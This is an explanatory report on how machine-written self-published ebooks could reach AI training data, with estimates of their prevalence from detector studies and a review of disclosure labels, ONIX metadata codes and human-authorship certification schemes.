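# Keeping machine-written books out of AI training data: lessons from ebook stores, libraries and book catalogues

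## How self-published ebooks could enter training data

A machine-written book is one whose text comes wholly or mostly from a language model. Few existed before late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, anyone with a chatbot has been able to produce a novel or a diet guide, or many of them. Many of these books are sold as self-published ebooks, because no publisher has to accept them first. Ebook stores, library vendors and the keepers of book databases have since tried to detect these books, label them or rank them lower in search results.

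Companies that train language models have a related problem. They train on huge quantities of text and value books as a source, but earlier models generated some of the newest books. A developer who wants to keep those books out of a new model's training data could borrow the booksellers' methods. How much this matters depends on whether the books can reach a training set, which depends on how self-published ebooks are distributed and how developers obtain books.

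### From the author to the store and the library

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most self-published books in the United States come out through Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's self-publishing platform. It also reports that more than 3.5 million self-published titles, including both human- and machine-written books, were registered in the United States in 2025, about 84% of all registered titles. On KDP, the author uploads a manuscript and a cover and fills in the title, author name and description. Amazon uses software and human reviewers to check submissions against its content rules, but nobody has to judge the book worth publishing, and listing it costs almost nothing.

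An author can then enrol the ebook in KDP Select, a free programme that places it in Amazon's reading subscription. In return, under the terms in Amazon's *KDP Select Enrollment*, no other store may carry the ebook for 90 days, and the period renews automatically unless the author turns renewal off. Print editions are exempt. Public libraries are now exempt too, which Amazon confirmed on September 9, 2025, according to Draft2Digital, a distributor of self-published books. Before that, exclusivity had kept enrolled ebooks out of libraries since the programme began in 2011.

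Draft2Digital is an aggregator, a company that takes books from many small publishers and authors and passes them on in bulk. Draft2Digital's *Partners* lists stores including Apple Books, Kobo and Barnes & Noble, and library vendors including OverDrive, Hoopla, cloudLibrary and BorrowBox. Amazon is also listed, but is available by invitation only. OverDrive supplies 38,000 libraries, schools and retailers. Library vendors generally offer a catalogue from which each library's staff choose, though Hoopla sends aggregators' titles to its own reviewers before adding them. An author who selects library vendors at an aggregator can therefore offer an ebook to librarians in several countries without dealing with any of them.

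The book carries two identifiers along this chain. The ISBN (International Standard Book Number) identifies one edition of one title in one format, so a paperback and an EPUB of the same novel should carry different ISBNs. The International ISBN Agency's *What is an ISBN?* explains that the 13 digits consist of a prefix, codes for the country or language area, the registrant and the particular publication, and a check digit that validates the rest arithmetically. The registrant is the publisher, who may be the author. The ASIN (Amazon Standard Identification Number) is Amazon's own ten-character code. Amazon's *Understanding ASINs* explains that every product in the store has one, not just books.

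Gaps in the ISBN system make machine-written books harder to trace. Amazon's *What is an ISBN and Imprint Name?* requires an ISBN for paperbacks and hardcovers but not for ebooks. A Kindle-only title may therefore have no ISBN, in which case a catalogue that relies on ISBNs will miss it. Every print edition that uses Amazon's free ISBN appears under the same imprint, "Independently published". Even when a book has an ISBN, the number contains no information about how the text was written.

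### AI-generated and AI-assisted

Since September 2023, Amazon has required KDP authors to disclose AI-generated content when they publish or republish a book. Its *Content Guidelines* define AI-generated content as text, images or translations that an AI tool created, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". Authors need not disclose AI-assisted content, which they created themselves and used AI tools to edit, refine or check for errors. Text that an author wrote after brainstorming with a chatbot also counts as AI-assisted.

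The distinction is clear in principle, but it depends on who produced the first draft. That is hard to check afterwards, since a machine draft heavily revised by a person can look much the same as a human draft heavily polished by a machine. Amazon's category of AI-generated content also covers more than machine-written books. It includes a human-written novel whose cover came from an image generator, and a human-written book translated by software. A developer who somehow obtained authors' answers to Amazon would therefore need to know which type of content each author had declared. When the rule came in, Publishers Weekly reported that Amazon had no immediate plan to tell the public which books were wholly AI-created.

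### What a training corpus is

A language model first learns to predict words from a very large body of text, its pretraining corpus. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, the short character sequences that a model processes. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants.

Building a corpus takes five broad steps. Collection gathers the raw material, such as web pages, computer code and book files. Text extraction turns that material into plain text, which for scanned pages requires optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads letters from an image. Deduplication removes repeated documents and passages. Quality filtering discards text that fails certain rules or that a small scoring model rates poorly. Mixing sets each source's share of the final corpus, and so how often the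 model trains on it.

A lawsuit produced an unusually detailed public account of how one company did this with books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, filed in August 2024, three writers sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for copying their work. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). Anthropic first assembled a permanent central library of millions of books. Its engineers browsed the files and their catalogue data to see each book's language and subject and whether its author was famous. They copied the sets they thought best for training, stripped out headers, footers and page numbers, deleted duplicates where they chose to, and converted the result into tokens. They also compared the effects of using more, fewer and different books.

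A book could therefore be in the library without being used to train a model. The training mixes for two models included different subsets of the scanned print books, each only a fraction of the collection. Anthropic came to place the most value on books with "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of". That preference probably works against the average machine-written ebook, but a machine-written book with competent prose could satisfy it.

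A 75,000-word novel is about 100,000 tokens, so a million machine-written novels of that length would supply about 100 billion tokens. Corpora for large models contain trillions, so these novels would be a small part of the whole, but they could be a large part of the recent fiction. Developers want recent books. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) notes a strong desire for newer texts, because historical ones can reflect a very different culture.

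### Pirate collections

Anthropic's first books came from pirate sites. In early 2021 a cofounder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 unauthorised copies. Anthropic then downloaded at least five million files from Library Genesis (LibGen) in June 2021 and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. These downloads predate ChatGPT, so they can contain almost nothing that a chatbot wrote. Whatever the legal position, a developer who still trains on downloads this old will take in few chatbot-written books from them.

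A newer download would not have this protection, because a pirate library that accepts new files can take in a self-published ebook from 2025 as easily as any other. Such books could plausibly enter training data this way, but Anthropic's downloads are too old to show how many do. The files may come with some description. The LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror downloads had separate catalogues with fields such as title, author and ISBN, while Books3 had little more than filenames.

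The law has made pirated books a less attractive source of training data. Judge Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission, but that Anthropic had no right to stock its library with pirated copies. The Authors Guild (2026) describes the settlement that followed as the largest copyright settlement in history. Entangled Text's *Meta called pirated book sites 'unsafe' and switched to scanning print books* (2026) reports that, according to writers suing Meta, an internal slide deck labelled pirated book datasets "Unsafe" and gave the Anthropic ruling as the reason for Project Vellum, a programme to scan print books.

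### Print books, bought and scanned

Anthropic had already turned to print books. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and approached distributors and retailers instead. The company spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Alsup held that this too was fair use, since each scan replaced a copy Anthropic had paid for.

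Others did the same. The Publisher's *Apple ran its own book scanning project, court papers say* (2026) dates both Project Vellum and Apple's equivalent, Project Borders, to 2025. According to Entangled Text's *Apple scanned print books for its AI* (2026), the writers suing Apple allege that it found buying and scanning print books cheaper than licensing ebooks, and they quote an Apple engineer on building a repository of all the world's printed information.

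A self-published book from 2025 can enter training data this way only if it has a print edition. KDP paperbacks have ISBNs and are sold alongside other books, so a buyer who wants every book has no reason to skip them. Buying used copies in bulk should also tilt the collection towards older and better-selling books, because titles that sold only a few copies rarely reach second-hand dealers. That tilt would act as a weak, unintended filter against machine-written books, but it would disappear if a company began ordering new titles from a distributor's list.

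### Library partnerships

Scans from research libraries are the safest book source. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) processed the books that Harvard Library had digitised with Google since 2006. Of the 1,075,899 volumes, they released 983,004 that they had identified as in the public domain, containing about 242 billion tokens. About 60% of the whole collection dates from 1820 to 1920. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a cleaned edition of the same collection with 217 billion tokens.

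*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an open corpus, takes its books from similar places, including Project Gutenberg, the Library of Congress and a set of more than 130,000 American books from before 1929. An ebook self-published in 2025 has essentially no way into any of these, because it will remain under copyright for decades.

Libraries, however, do lend current self-published ebooks. Chakrabarty and colleagues collected the full texts of 14,419 self-published novels from 2023 to 2026 by writing to authors, borrowing through the library apps Libby and Hoopla, and buying the rest from Amazon. They used the books to study the market and did not train a model on them. Still, if a university team can lawfully collect that many recent ebooks, a well-funded developer could collect far more, at least by purchase.

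### Licences

The best-known licences cover established publishers. *An AI Licensing Platform Takes Off* (Vatner, 2025) reports that HarperCollins agreed to let Microsoft train on some of its nonfiction for $5,000 a book, half of it for the author. Deals like this leave out self-published ebooks. Created by Humans, a startup that negotiates with AI companies on authors' behalf, accepts self-published books, but it had closed no deals by January 2025, according to *Major authors hope new AI licensing site will help them keep control* (Alabama Public Radio, 2025).

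Aggregators could bring many more self-published ebooks into training data by licensing them in bulk. After AI developers and data brokers approached Draft2Digital, it surveyed its community, which accounted for more than a million books. In that survey, 49.5% of respondents said no price would persuade them to license a novel even for a use that did not compete with authors, and 11.1% would have considered less than $100. Draft2Digital announced in 2024 that it would not offer AI licensing for the time being. If it had, a disproportionate share of the lowest-priced offers might well have come from people selling machine-written books, because someone who produces a hundred titles a year is less attached to each one than someone who spent three years on a single book. Developers who license in bulk and choose books by price should therefore ask how the books were written.

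### Free copies and previews on the web

Many corpora start from crawls of the public web, which pick up excerpts from books. Alsup noted that Anthropic may have copied portions of the plaintiffs' books while collecting reviews, academic papers and blog posts. Self-published authors have good reason to post excerpts, since a free opening chapter advertises the book. According to the advice site Just Publishing Advice, KDP Select forbids giving the whole ebook away elsewhere but allows a sample of up to 10%. For a 75,000-word novel, that is 7,500 words, or about 10,000 tokens. Authors outside the programme can post the entire book.

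Ebooks from 2025 and 2026 can easily enter training data this way, and they are hard to filter out. A scanned paperback has a copyright page and an ISBN, and a licensed file is covered by a contract, but a chapter on an author's blog may have no publisher, identifier or reliable date. The corpus builder then has only the text and the web address to go on.

It is hard for outsiders to establish how much machine-written book text has entered training data by any of these routes. During the *Bartz* case, Anthropic produced a spreadsheet showing the composition of various training mixes, then clawed it back in April 2025, and the dispute over it was still unresolved when Judge Alsup ruled. Even that spreadsheet might not have shown how many of the books were machine-written, because a list of sources can include that number only if someone has already tested the books for machine-written text.

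## How many new books are written by machine

Researchers have started counting the machine-written books on sale, though outsiders cannot count those in a training set. The best figures come from two 2026 studies. One sampled Amazon ebooks on every subject and found AI text in more than half of those released in 2025. The other tested whole novels and found that a fifth contained more than 25% AI text. The two figures are much closer when they cover the same year and use the same definition.

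### Ebooks on every subject

The broader study is *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, a working paper by the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026). They had no complete list of Amazon's new books, so they used the store's advanced search and recorded the number of results for English-language ebooks published each month from 2020 to 2025 in each of Amazon's 30 categories. Amazon gives exact numbers only below 1,000 and rounds the largest to the nearest 10,000, so for the seven biggest categories they added up the results for 148 subcategories instead.

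Monthly releases stood at about 100,000 from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. A chart in *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by NBER, the research organisation that issued the paper, shows them rising slowly to about 120,000 before ChatGPT appeared, so AI may not account for all of the growth. Annual releases grew less sharply than the monthly rate, rising 2.4-fold from 1.29 million in 2022 to 3.08 million in 2025. Amazon said that its own data showed less growth but declined to release the numbers, according to FlowingData's *Generated book slop* (2026), which quotes the New York Times.

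Reimers and Waldfogel estimated how many of these books contain AI text by drawing a random sample of 331,360 titles, about 160 per category and month. For 48,193 of them, they ran a 1,000-word preview from Amazon through a detector made by Pangram Labs, which estimates from the text alone whether a language model wrote it. They counted a book as AI unless the detector classified the preview as fully human, and weighted the results to represent all releases. The last two columns of the table below are their release counts multiplied by their AI shares.

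| Year | New ebooks | Share with AI text | With AI text | Without AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | near 0% | near 0 | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 0.41 million | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 0.62 million | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.62 million | 1.45 million |

These are averages for each year. The monthly share topped 60% during 2025.

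False alarms cannot explain the rise, because the detector flagged almost none of the 9,923 sampled titles from 2020 to 2022. The release counts also support the detector's results. If AI accounted for every release above the 2022 level, its share of releases would be 27% in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 58% in 2025, close to what the detector found. This assumes that people would have kept publishing at the 2022 rate without AI. Nobody can check that, but the number of books without AI text has stayed fairly steady.

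It is less clear how many of these books a model mostly wrote. A thousand words is a small part of a book, and an author might have used a chatbot only for the introduction. Still, the detector classified only about 5% of the previews as mixed and nearly all the others as wholly human or wholly AI, which suggests that most of the flagged authors used AI for more than polishing a few sentences. Surveys of authors don't help much. Reimers and Waldfogel cite one from April 2025 in which 45% of 1,229 authors said they used AI to "assist with their work", but that could include brainstorming or marketing, which need not leave any AI text in the book.

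Growth varied widely by subject. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, travel releases grew 9.1-fold, sports and outdoors 6.9-fold and self-help 5.3-fold. Romance grew 3.1-fold, literature and fiction only 1.3-fold, and education and teaching shrank slightly. Travel and computer books also had some of the highest shares of AI text, while comics had the lowest. According to FlowingData, the economists had expected romance to be the most affected genre. The actual pattern is probably worse for AI developers than the expected one, because they want nonfiction partly for its facts.

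Reimers and Waldfogel have revised the paper substantially, so it matters which version people quote. In January 2026, they inferred AI's effects from the timing and pattern of releases and estimated that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay, by a quarter to a half. In May, they added the detector results and cut the estimate to about 7% for 2025. In the abstract of a later revision, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they write that AI raises consumer surplus "only modestly". Every version reports that releases tripled, and the latest abstract still puts the AI share of 2025 releases above half.

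### Whole novels

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested complete books, but only self-published genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy and thrillers. They started with all such titles released between January 2023 and March 2026 and excluded any whose Amazon sales rank had never been better than 1.5 million, which removed listings with essentially no sales. From the rest they drew a random sample of 15,000, the most they could afford to test in full, roughly in proportion to each genre's share of new releases. Dropping titles without usable sales data left 14,419.

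They removed copyright pages, author biographies, adverts and similar material, then ran every chapter through a later version of the Pangram detector. The detector divides the text into short stretches called windows and labels each one. A book's score is the percentage of its windows not labelled "Human Written". On this measure, 9,068 books (62.9%) had no AI text, 2,471 (17.1%) had some but no more than 25%, and 2,880 (20.0%) had more than 25%.

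The 25% cutoff is a choice, and the team also reported results for others. About 25% of the novels were more than one-tenth AI text, and 15% were more than half, which is closer to what people usually mean by a machine-written book. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, adds that nearly 1,000 novels, roughly 7% of the sample, were more than 90% AI text. Among the novels with any AI text, about two in five were mostly AI.

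The paper also reports that the catalogue of released titles grew 38-fold, but this count is cumulative. It starts with the sampled titles released in the first quarter of 2023 and adds each later quarter's releases through the first quarter of 2026. Steady publishing over those 13 quarters would have produced a 13-fold increase, so a 38-fold increase means that an average quarter had about three times as many releases as the first one. Even that is much faster than the growth in Amazon's ebooks as a whole over roughly the same period, so it probably reflects the sample as much as the market.

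### Why the figures differ

The headline figures, over half and 20%, differ partly because the first covers only 2025 and the second pools releases from more than three years. They also use different thresholds. Reimers and Waldfogel counted books with any AI text in the preview, while the 20% figure includes only novels with more than 25% AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues also reported results by release year for novels that sold at least one copy around launch, as nearly all did, which allows a closer comparison.

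| Measure | 2023 releases | 2025 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Reimers and Waldfogel: all subjects, any AI text in the preview | 23% | 53% |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues: genre fiction, any AI text in the full book | 34% | 47% |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues: genre fiction, more than 25% AI text | 13% | 29% |

With any AI text as the threshold for both, the 2025 figures are only six points apart.

Testing the full text should raise the share, since a preview misses a novel whose only machine-written chapter comes near the end. That probably explains why the novels had the higher figure in 2023, when the detector flagged 21% of them as containing a little AI text. A whole book also gives the detector many more passages to misjudge, so some of those novels may contain no AI text.

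The choice of books has the opposite effect. Reimers and Waldfogel included every release, and about four in ten titles in their larger sample had no sales rank when they checked in April 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues left out books that had hardly sold, which would have removed a larger share of AI books than of other books, because AI books tend to sell less. Genre fiction should also have a lower AI share than ebooks overall, since romance and general fiction had some of the lowest AI shares of the 30 categories in the Amazon-wide sample.

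Both studies relied on Pangram's detector, so they are not fully independent. If the detector misses a kind of machine-written text, such as text reworked to escape detection, both figures are too low.

The useful number for a developer is the base rate, the share of machine-written books in a particular collection before filtering. It is close to zero for a library of scans from before 2023, perhaps 15% for self-published genre fiction that sells at least a little, and probably higher for new travel guides. The rate rises with each release year, so one measured on books from 2023 would be far too low for books from 2025.

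### ISBN counts

The number of ISBNs did not rise consistently from 2023 onwards, as one might expect it to if machine-written books were flooding the whole industry. Publishers Weekly's *Book Output Topped 4 Million in 2025* (2026) gives figures from Bowker, which issues ISBNs in the United States. Self-published titles rose from 2.46 million in 2022 to 2.64 million in 2023, fell to 2.55 million in 2024 and then rose 38.7% to 3.53 million in 2025. Traditionally published titles rose by only 10% between 2022 and 2025, from about 584,000 to 642,000.

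Reimers and Waldfogel cite a different Bowker series, in which the number of new books fell more steeply, from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. Copyright registrations for books and similar works did not surge either, going from 152,000 in 2020 to 156,000 in 2024 with some swings in between. The economists conclude that the surge in new books is largely digital and centred on Amazon.

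Jane Friedman's *Book output tops 4 million in 2025 in the US*, from a publishing industry newsletter, points out that the true number of books is higher than Bowker's count because Kindle ebooks need no ISBN. But each format of a book gets its own ISBN, which inflates the count. ISBN counts are therefore a poor measure of how many new texts exist, and an even worse measure of how many were written by machine.

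The 2025 jump is hard to interpret. Andrew Kovacs, a marketing manager at Bowker, attributed it to new tools that help authors write, publish and market books, and to the ease of issuing one title in several formats. Six genres accounted for more than half of the increase. They included travel and self-help, two of the fastest-growing categories on Amazon, which is consistent with AI playing a large part. But they also included games and activities, with 354,684 self-published titles in 2025. Many of those presumably contain little running text.

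### Surveys by a detection company

Fraiman (2026), in *63% of All Religious Books on Amazon are Likely AI-Written*, describes a scan of 2,034 books by Originality.ai, a company that sells AI detection software. Most of the books were published between January and June 2026. The scan flagged 1,272 of the 2,034 as likely AI because their preview text scored 50 or more out of 100 on the company's detector. The share flagged ranged from 78% for books on witchcraft to 22% for books on Satanism, though the smallest groups had fewer than 50 titles.

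The report's title is too broad. The scan covered only new books in 14 chosen subcategories that were available in paperback and had an average rating of at least four stars. It did not cover all the religious books on Amazon, most of which must be older. Even for new books, 63% looks high. In Reimers and Waldfogel's sample, religion and spirituality had a lower share of AI text than most categories, and the average for all subjects in 2025 was 53%. The later dates may explain some of the difference, and the choice of books and detector could explain more.

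The company has produced higher figures for other subjects. PPC Land's *Amazon's self-help market drowns in AI-generated content* reports 77% for the sample text of 844 self-help books, and The Week's *That herbal remedy book in Amazon wishlist is likely 'written by AI'* (2025) reports 82% for more than 500 herbal remedy books. These surveys suggest that some niches are now mostly AI-written. But the company benefits from alarming results and chooses which niches to scan, so its percentages are not a reliable guide to books in general.

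### The flood measured in tokens

A rough estimate of how much text this adds up to can assume 150,000 machine-written books a month, averaging 40,000 words each. The number of books lies between the 2025 average of about 135,000 Amazon ebooks with AI text a month and the late-2025 rate of more than 180,000. Neither study gives an average length, but 40,000 words is reasonable for paperbacks, because the likely-AI books in Fraiman's survey averaged 170 pages, or about 42,500 words at 250 words a page. Kindle-only titles may well be shorter.

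At that rate, machine-written books amount to 6 billion words a month and 72 billion a year, or about 96 billion tokens a year.

This estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because it counts every book with any AI text as wholly machine-written. Among the novels with any AI text, two in five were mostly AI. If the same share held for all books with AI text, the mostly-AI books would supply about 39 billion tokens. Halving the assumed book length would halve both figures.

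Even by the higher estimate, a year of machine-written books is small compared with the web. It would equal about 2% of the 4.7-trillion-token snapshot of web text that Chakrabarty and colleagues searched to check whether phrases in novels were rare.

The output of machine-written ebooks is very large compared with collections of books. At 96 billion tokens a year, it would match the 242 billion tokens of Harvard Library's public-domain collection in two and a half years. The ebooks would outnumber the collection's 983,004 volumes within seven months, though the average Harvard volume is more than four times as long.

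The proportion is higher still among new books. Of Amazon's 2025 ebooks, 1.62 million contained AI text and 1.45 million did not. The books without it are probably longer, since the likely-human paperbacks in Fraiman's survey averaged 208 pages and the likely-AI ones averaged 170. If the same difference in length held for all ebooks, a developer who acquired every Amazon ebook from 2025 would get nearly half the words from books containing AI text.

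## Labels, metadata codes and certificates supplied by publishers

The easiest way to find out whether a language model wrote a book is to ask the publisher, who for a self-published ebook is usually the author. Amazon and some library vendors already ask, and the book trade has standard codes for recording the answer. A corpus builder who obtained the answers could easily filter on them without examining the books' text. But publishers often have good reason not to disclose that a model wrote a book.

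### Amazon's disclosure rule

On September 6, 2023, Amazon began requiring authors to declare AI-generated content, according to The Bookseller's *Amazon revises KDP guidelines to compel disclosure of AI content*. Amazon may have no declaration for a book published before that date and not republished since. The guidelines set no minimum amount, so an author presumably has to declare a novel with one machine-drafted chapter.

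Amazon never shows readers the answers. Friedman's *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification* prints a March 2026 letter from Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, an American writers' association. She writes that the Guild tried to persuade Amazon to publish the answers and that Amazon still refuses. Amazon also develops language models, so it could in principle use the answers to filter its own training data. Any other developer would need Amazon's cooperation.

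Amazon's guidelines set no specific penalty for a false answer. Amazon may ask for more information before a book goes on sale, and it investigates books that people report. It rejects or removes books that break its rules, and the publisher can appeal. But readers can't see the answers, so they can hardly report a false one, and even if someone did, Amazon would have to establish who wrote the first draft. An author who lies probably runs little risk unless something else about the book attracts attention.

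A small book site may offer a more useful model. MyBibliotheca's *Disclosing AI on ARC and The Commons* (2026) announces that authors who used AI must say so and choose from a list that separates writing, editing, brainstorming, translation, narration and cover art. Readers see the answer beside the book, with a warning that nobody has verified it. A corpus builder could use such a list to distinguish a machine-written novel from a human-written one with a machine-made cover.

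### Codes in the book trade's own records

Publishers describe their books to shops and libraries in ONIX, a standard format with fields for the title, contributors, price, subject and much else. EDItEUR, the international organisation that maintains ONIX, publishes numbered lists of the codes that can go in each field. In 2023 it added code 09 to List 19, which covers contributors who have no personal name. The code means that a generative AI system helped create the book's content. In a record for an invented novel, it would look like this:

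```xml
<Contributor>
  <SequenceNumber>1</SequenceNumber>
  <ContributorRole>A01</ContributorRole>  <!-- written by -->
  <PersonName>Maria Lind</PersonName>
</Contributor>
<Contributor>
  <SequenceNumber>2</SequenceNumber>
  <ContributorRole>Z01</ContributorRole>  <!-- assisted by -->
  <UnnamedPersons>09</UnnamedPersons>     <!-- AI -->
</Contributor>
```

The ONIX record doesn't show what the AI did. BookNet Canada's *ONIX Codelist 62 released* (2023) reproduces EDItEUR's example of a book written by a person and illustrated by someone who worked from AI-generated pictures. The AI is listed exactly as above, as a separate contributor that "assisted", with nothing to connect it to the illustrations. A corpus builder who dropped every book with code 09 would therefore lose some books written entirely by people. The wording also conflicts with Amazon's, because a chatbot that drafted half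 the chapters would typically be listed in ONIX as having "assisted", while Amazon would call those chapters AI-generated.

Publishers can leave out the code that identifies a book as AI-generated. Hoopla's *Transparency by Design* says the industry still doesn't require standard metadata for AI-generated ebooks, which leaves library vendors with incomplete and inconsistent data. BookNet Canada's *Aspects of AI in ONIX* (2023) quotes EDItEUR's argument that reputable publishers should identify such books because some resellers limit or ban them. These restrictions make the code useful to resellers, but they also give publishers a reason to omit it.

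EDItEUR added codes for the opposite claim in the summer of 2026. Both belong to List 73, which describes links to web pages. Code 55 marks a link to an outside organisation's certificate that a book has no AI-generated content, and code 56 marks a link to the publisher's own declaration. A certified author's entry might look like this:

```xml
<Contributor>
  <ContributorRole>A01</ContributorRole>
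  <PersonName>Tomas Reyes</PersonName>
  <Website>
    <WebsiteRole>55</WebsiteRole>         <!-- outside certificate -->
    <WebsiteDescription>Human Authored</WebsiteDescription>
    <WebsiteLink>[address of this book's certificate]</WebsiteLink>
  </Website>
</Contributor>
```

BookNet Canada's *ONIX Codelist 74 released* explains that the link must lead to a page about the particular book, because a link to the scheme's homepage would prove nothing. Software could follow the link and check that the certificate exists. Code 56 offers much less protection when the author is also the publisher, because it then records only the author's own claim. EDItEUR describes both codes as exploratory, partly because the certification schemes differ in what they cover.

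### What the certificates check

Human Authored, Books By People and Proudly Human all allow some use of AI for tasks such as spelling, but refuse books in which AI generated a meaningful amount of the text. They differ most in how they check whether a book meets these rules.

The Authors Guild opened its Human Authored certification to members in January 2025 and to all American authors and publishers in March 2026, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026). Authors prove their identity, sign a licence agreement promising that people wrote the text, and receive a numbered mark that anyone can look up in a public database, but nobody examines the manuscript. The Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* explains that it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text, so it relies on legal liability. An author who lies breaches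 the contract, infringes a trademark and may commit consumer fraud. The Guild also limits how many titles one person can register in a year and charges non-members $10 per title.

The Authors Guild has tightened the rules for its Human Authored certification since the launch. In January 2025, *AG Launches Human Authored Certification to Preserve Authenticity in Literature* allowed research and brainstorming with AI as long as a person wrote the text. The FAQ now allows brainstorming only "at a very high level" and treats using AI to develop characters and plot as outside the spirit of the scheme. Authors may use AI to correct individual words, but a book doesn't qualify if AI rewrote its sentences.

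Books By People, a British company that works through publishers, started in 2025 by certifying whole publishers, based on sample titles and editorial practices. Its co-founder Esme Dennys told Publishers Weekly (2025) that it had rejected detection software as too easy to fool and too error-prone. It now reviews each title, using accounts of how the book was written, the manuscript's history and what it calls "signature analysis". This is more useful to a corpus builder than a bare promise. But a chatbot can also produce plausible early drafts, so the review makes cheating more work without ruling it out.

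Proudly Human, a certification company founded by Australia's former chief scientist Alan Finkel and the former university executive Trevor Woods, uses AI detectors. The Reuters Institute describes how the company certifies text. Applicants verify an email address and phone number, pay, and declare that they stayed within the company's limits on AI use. Several detectors then analyse the text, and the company combines their results into a single probability that it is AI-generated. The company refuses certification if the probability is high, and a person reviews unclear cases. Authors can appeal. The company later checks that the published version matches the one it certified.

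| | Human Authored | Books By People | Proudly Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI uses allowed | Correcting spelling and grammar, making an index, very general brainstorming | Spelling and formatting; Geek Native also lists brainstorming | Spelling, grammar, research, transcription, early brainstorming |
| Check on the text | None | Review of how the book was written | Several detectors, with human review of unclear cases |
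| Other safeguards | Identity check, contract, yearly limit on titles | Publisher membership, planned annual spot checks | Identity check, legal declaration, later audits |

The entries for Books By People draw on its definition of human writing, as given in Rare Book Monthly, and on Geek Native's *Can an Organic Literature stamp save human authors from the AI flood*. Some of the entries for Proudly Human come from BriefGlance's *Human-Certified* (2026).

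Proudly Human's accuracy is hard to judge. *My Certified Organic, Biodynamic, Wildcrafted, Cold-pressed, Unfiltered Novel* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that its founders expect to be right 99% of the time, but they keep the method secret so that people can't game it. A single accuracy figure also doesn't separate human books refused from machine-written books certified, and a corpus builder cares mostly about the second kind of mistake. In the founders' favourite success, a philosopher submitted an essay of his own and one that he had painstakingly trained Claude to write in his style, and the system caught Claude's.

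Another scheme, Verify My Writing, failed a similar test. It issues a certificate to any text that scores at least 95 out of 100 for human writing on Pangram's detector. Bartz (2026), in *We needed a way to take AI use away from accusation*, reports that the writer Ron Charles had ChatGPT write a short item in his voice, submitted it and received a certificate for "100% Human Based" text. It took 90 seconds and cost $10. This isn't good evidence about books, because a whole novel gives a detector far more text to work with, but it does show that a certificate based on a single detector's score is weak evidence of human writing.

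Anyone who filters on certificates should record which scheme issued each one. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes an earlier service, Authortegrity, that planned to count a book as human-authored if a person had created at least half of it, though the service was on hold by January 2026. Writer Beware also argues that schemes based on an author's promise mislead the public, since most people will assume that someone checked. A developer whose database has only a yes-or-no field for "certified human" could make the same mistake.

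One Human Authored registration covers every format of the same text, but the Guild asks for only one ISBN or ASIN to identify it. If the author supplied the ebook's ASIN, searching for a scanned paperback's ISBN could miss the certificate, so the corpus builder should also match on title and author. Translations need separate certificates, because a human-written novel can have a machine-made translation.

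### Libby's planned reader controls

OverDrive's library app Libby is about to give labels a much more visible role. Somers (2026), in *Libby Clarifies AI Policy, Faces Backlash For Including AI-Created Titles*, reported that OverDrive drew criticism in January 2026 after it explained on social media that it doesn't exclude AI-generated books. Under the policy set out in *Harnessing AI Responsibly*, OverDrive asks publishers to identify content created with AI assistance.

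Later in 2026, OverDrive's new chief executive, Marc DeBevoise, described a setting that would let readers choose whether to see AI-generated content. Roettgers's *How digital library app Libby prepares for the AI onslaught* reports that the setting will cover AI authorship, AI narration, machine translation and AI-generated art. Ainauten's *Libby will filter out AI content, kind of*, an automated news summary, says OverDrive doesn't plan to run its own detector. The setting will therefore depend on what publishers declare.

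Letting readers hide books labelled as made with AI could make the labels less reliable. A publisher who admits to using AI already risks some disapproval, and an honest label will now also hide the book from readers who use the setting. Unless OverDrive or the libraries check some of the unlabelled books, machine-written books without a label will stay visible, and the setting will mostly hurt publishers who answer truthfully.

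OverDrive's request to label books made with AI *assistance* creates another problem because it is broader than Amazon's rule. A scrupulous novelist who used a chatbot to correct commas might declare it, while someone who generates a book a week might not. A developer who excluded every labelled book could therefore remove more careful human writing than machine-written text.

### Legal duties to label text

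Current laws apply to few books, so they do little to counter these incentives. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which was scheduled to apply from August 2, 2026, contains two relevant duties. The first requires companies that provide text-generating systems to mark the output as artificial in a form that software can read, as far as this is technically feasible, unless the system only helps with standard editing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market more time to comply. Pasting the text into a manuscript may remove the mark, though a watermark in the choice of words can survive copying.

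The second duty requires people and companies that use AI professionally to produce text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose that the text is AI-generated. This clearly does not cover a romance novel, but it may cover a guide to treating diabetes. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A self-publisher who reads the guide and takes responsibility for it could probably use this exception.

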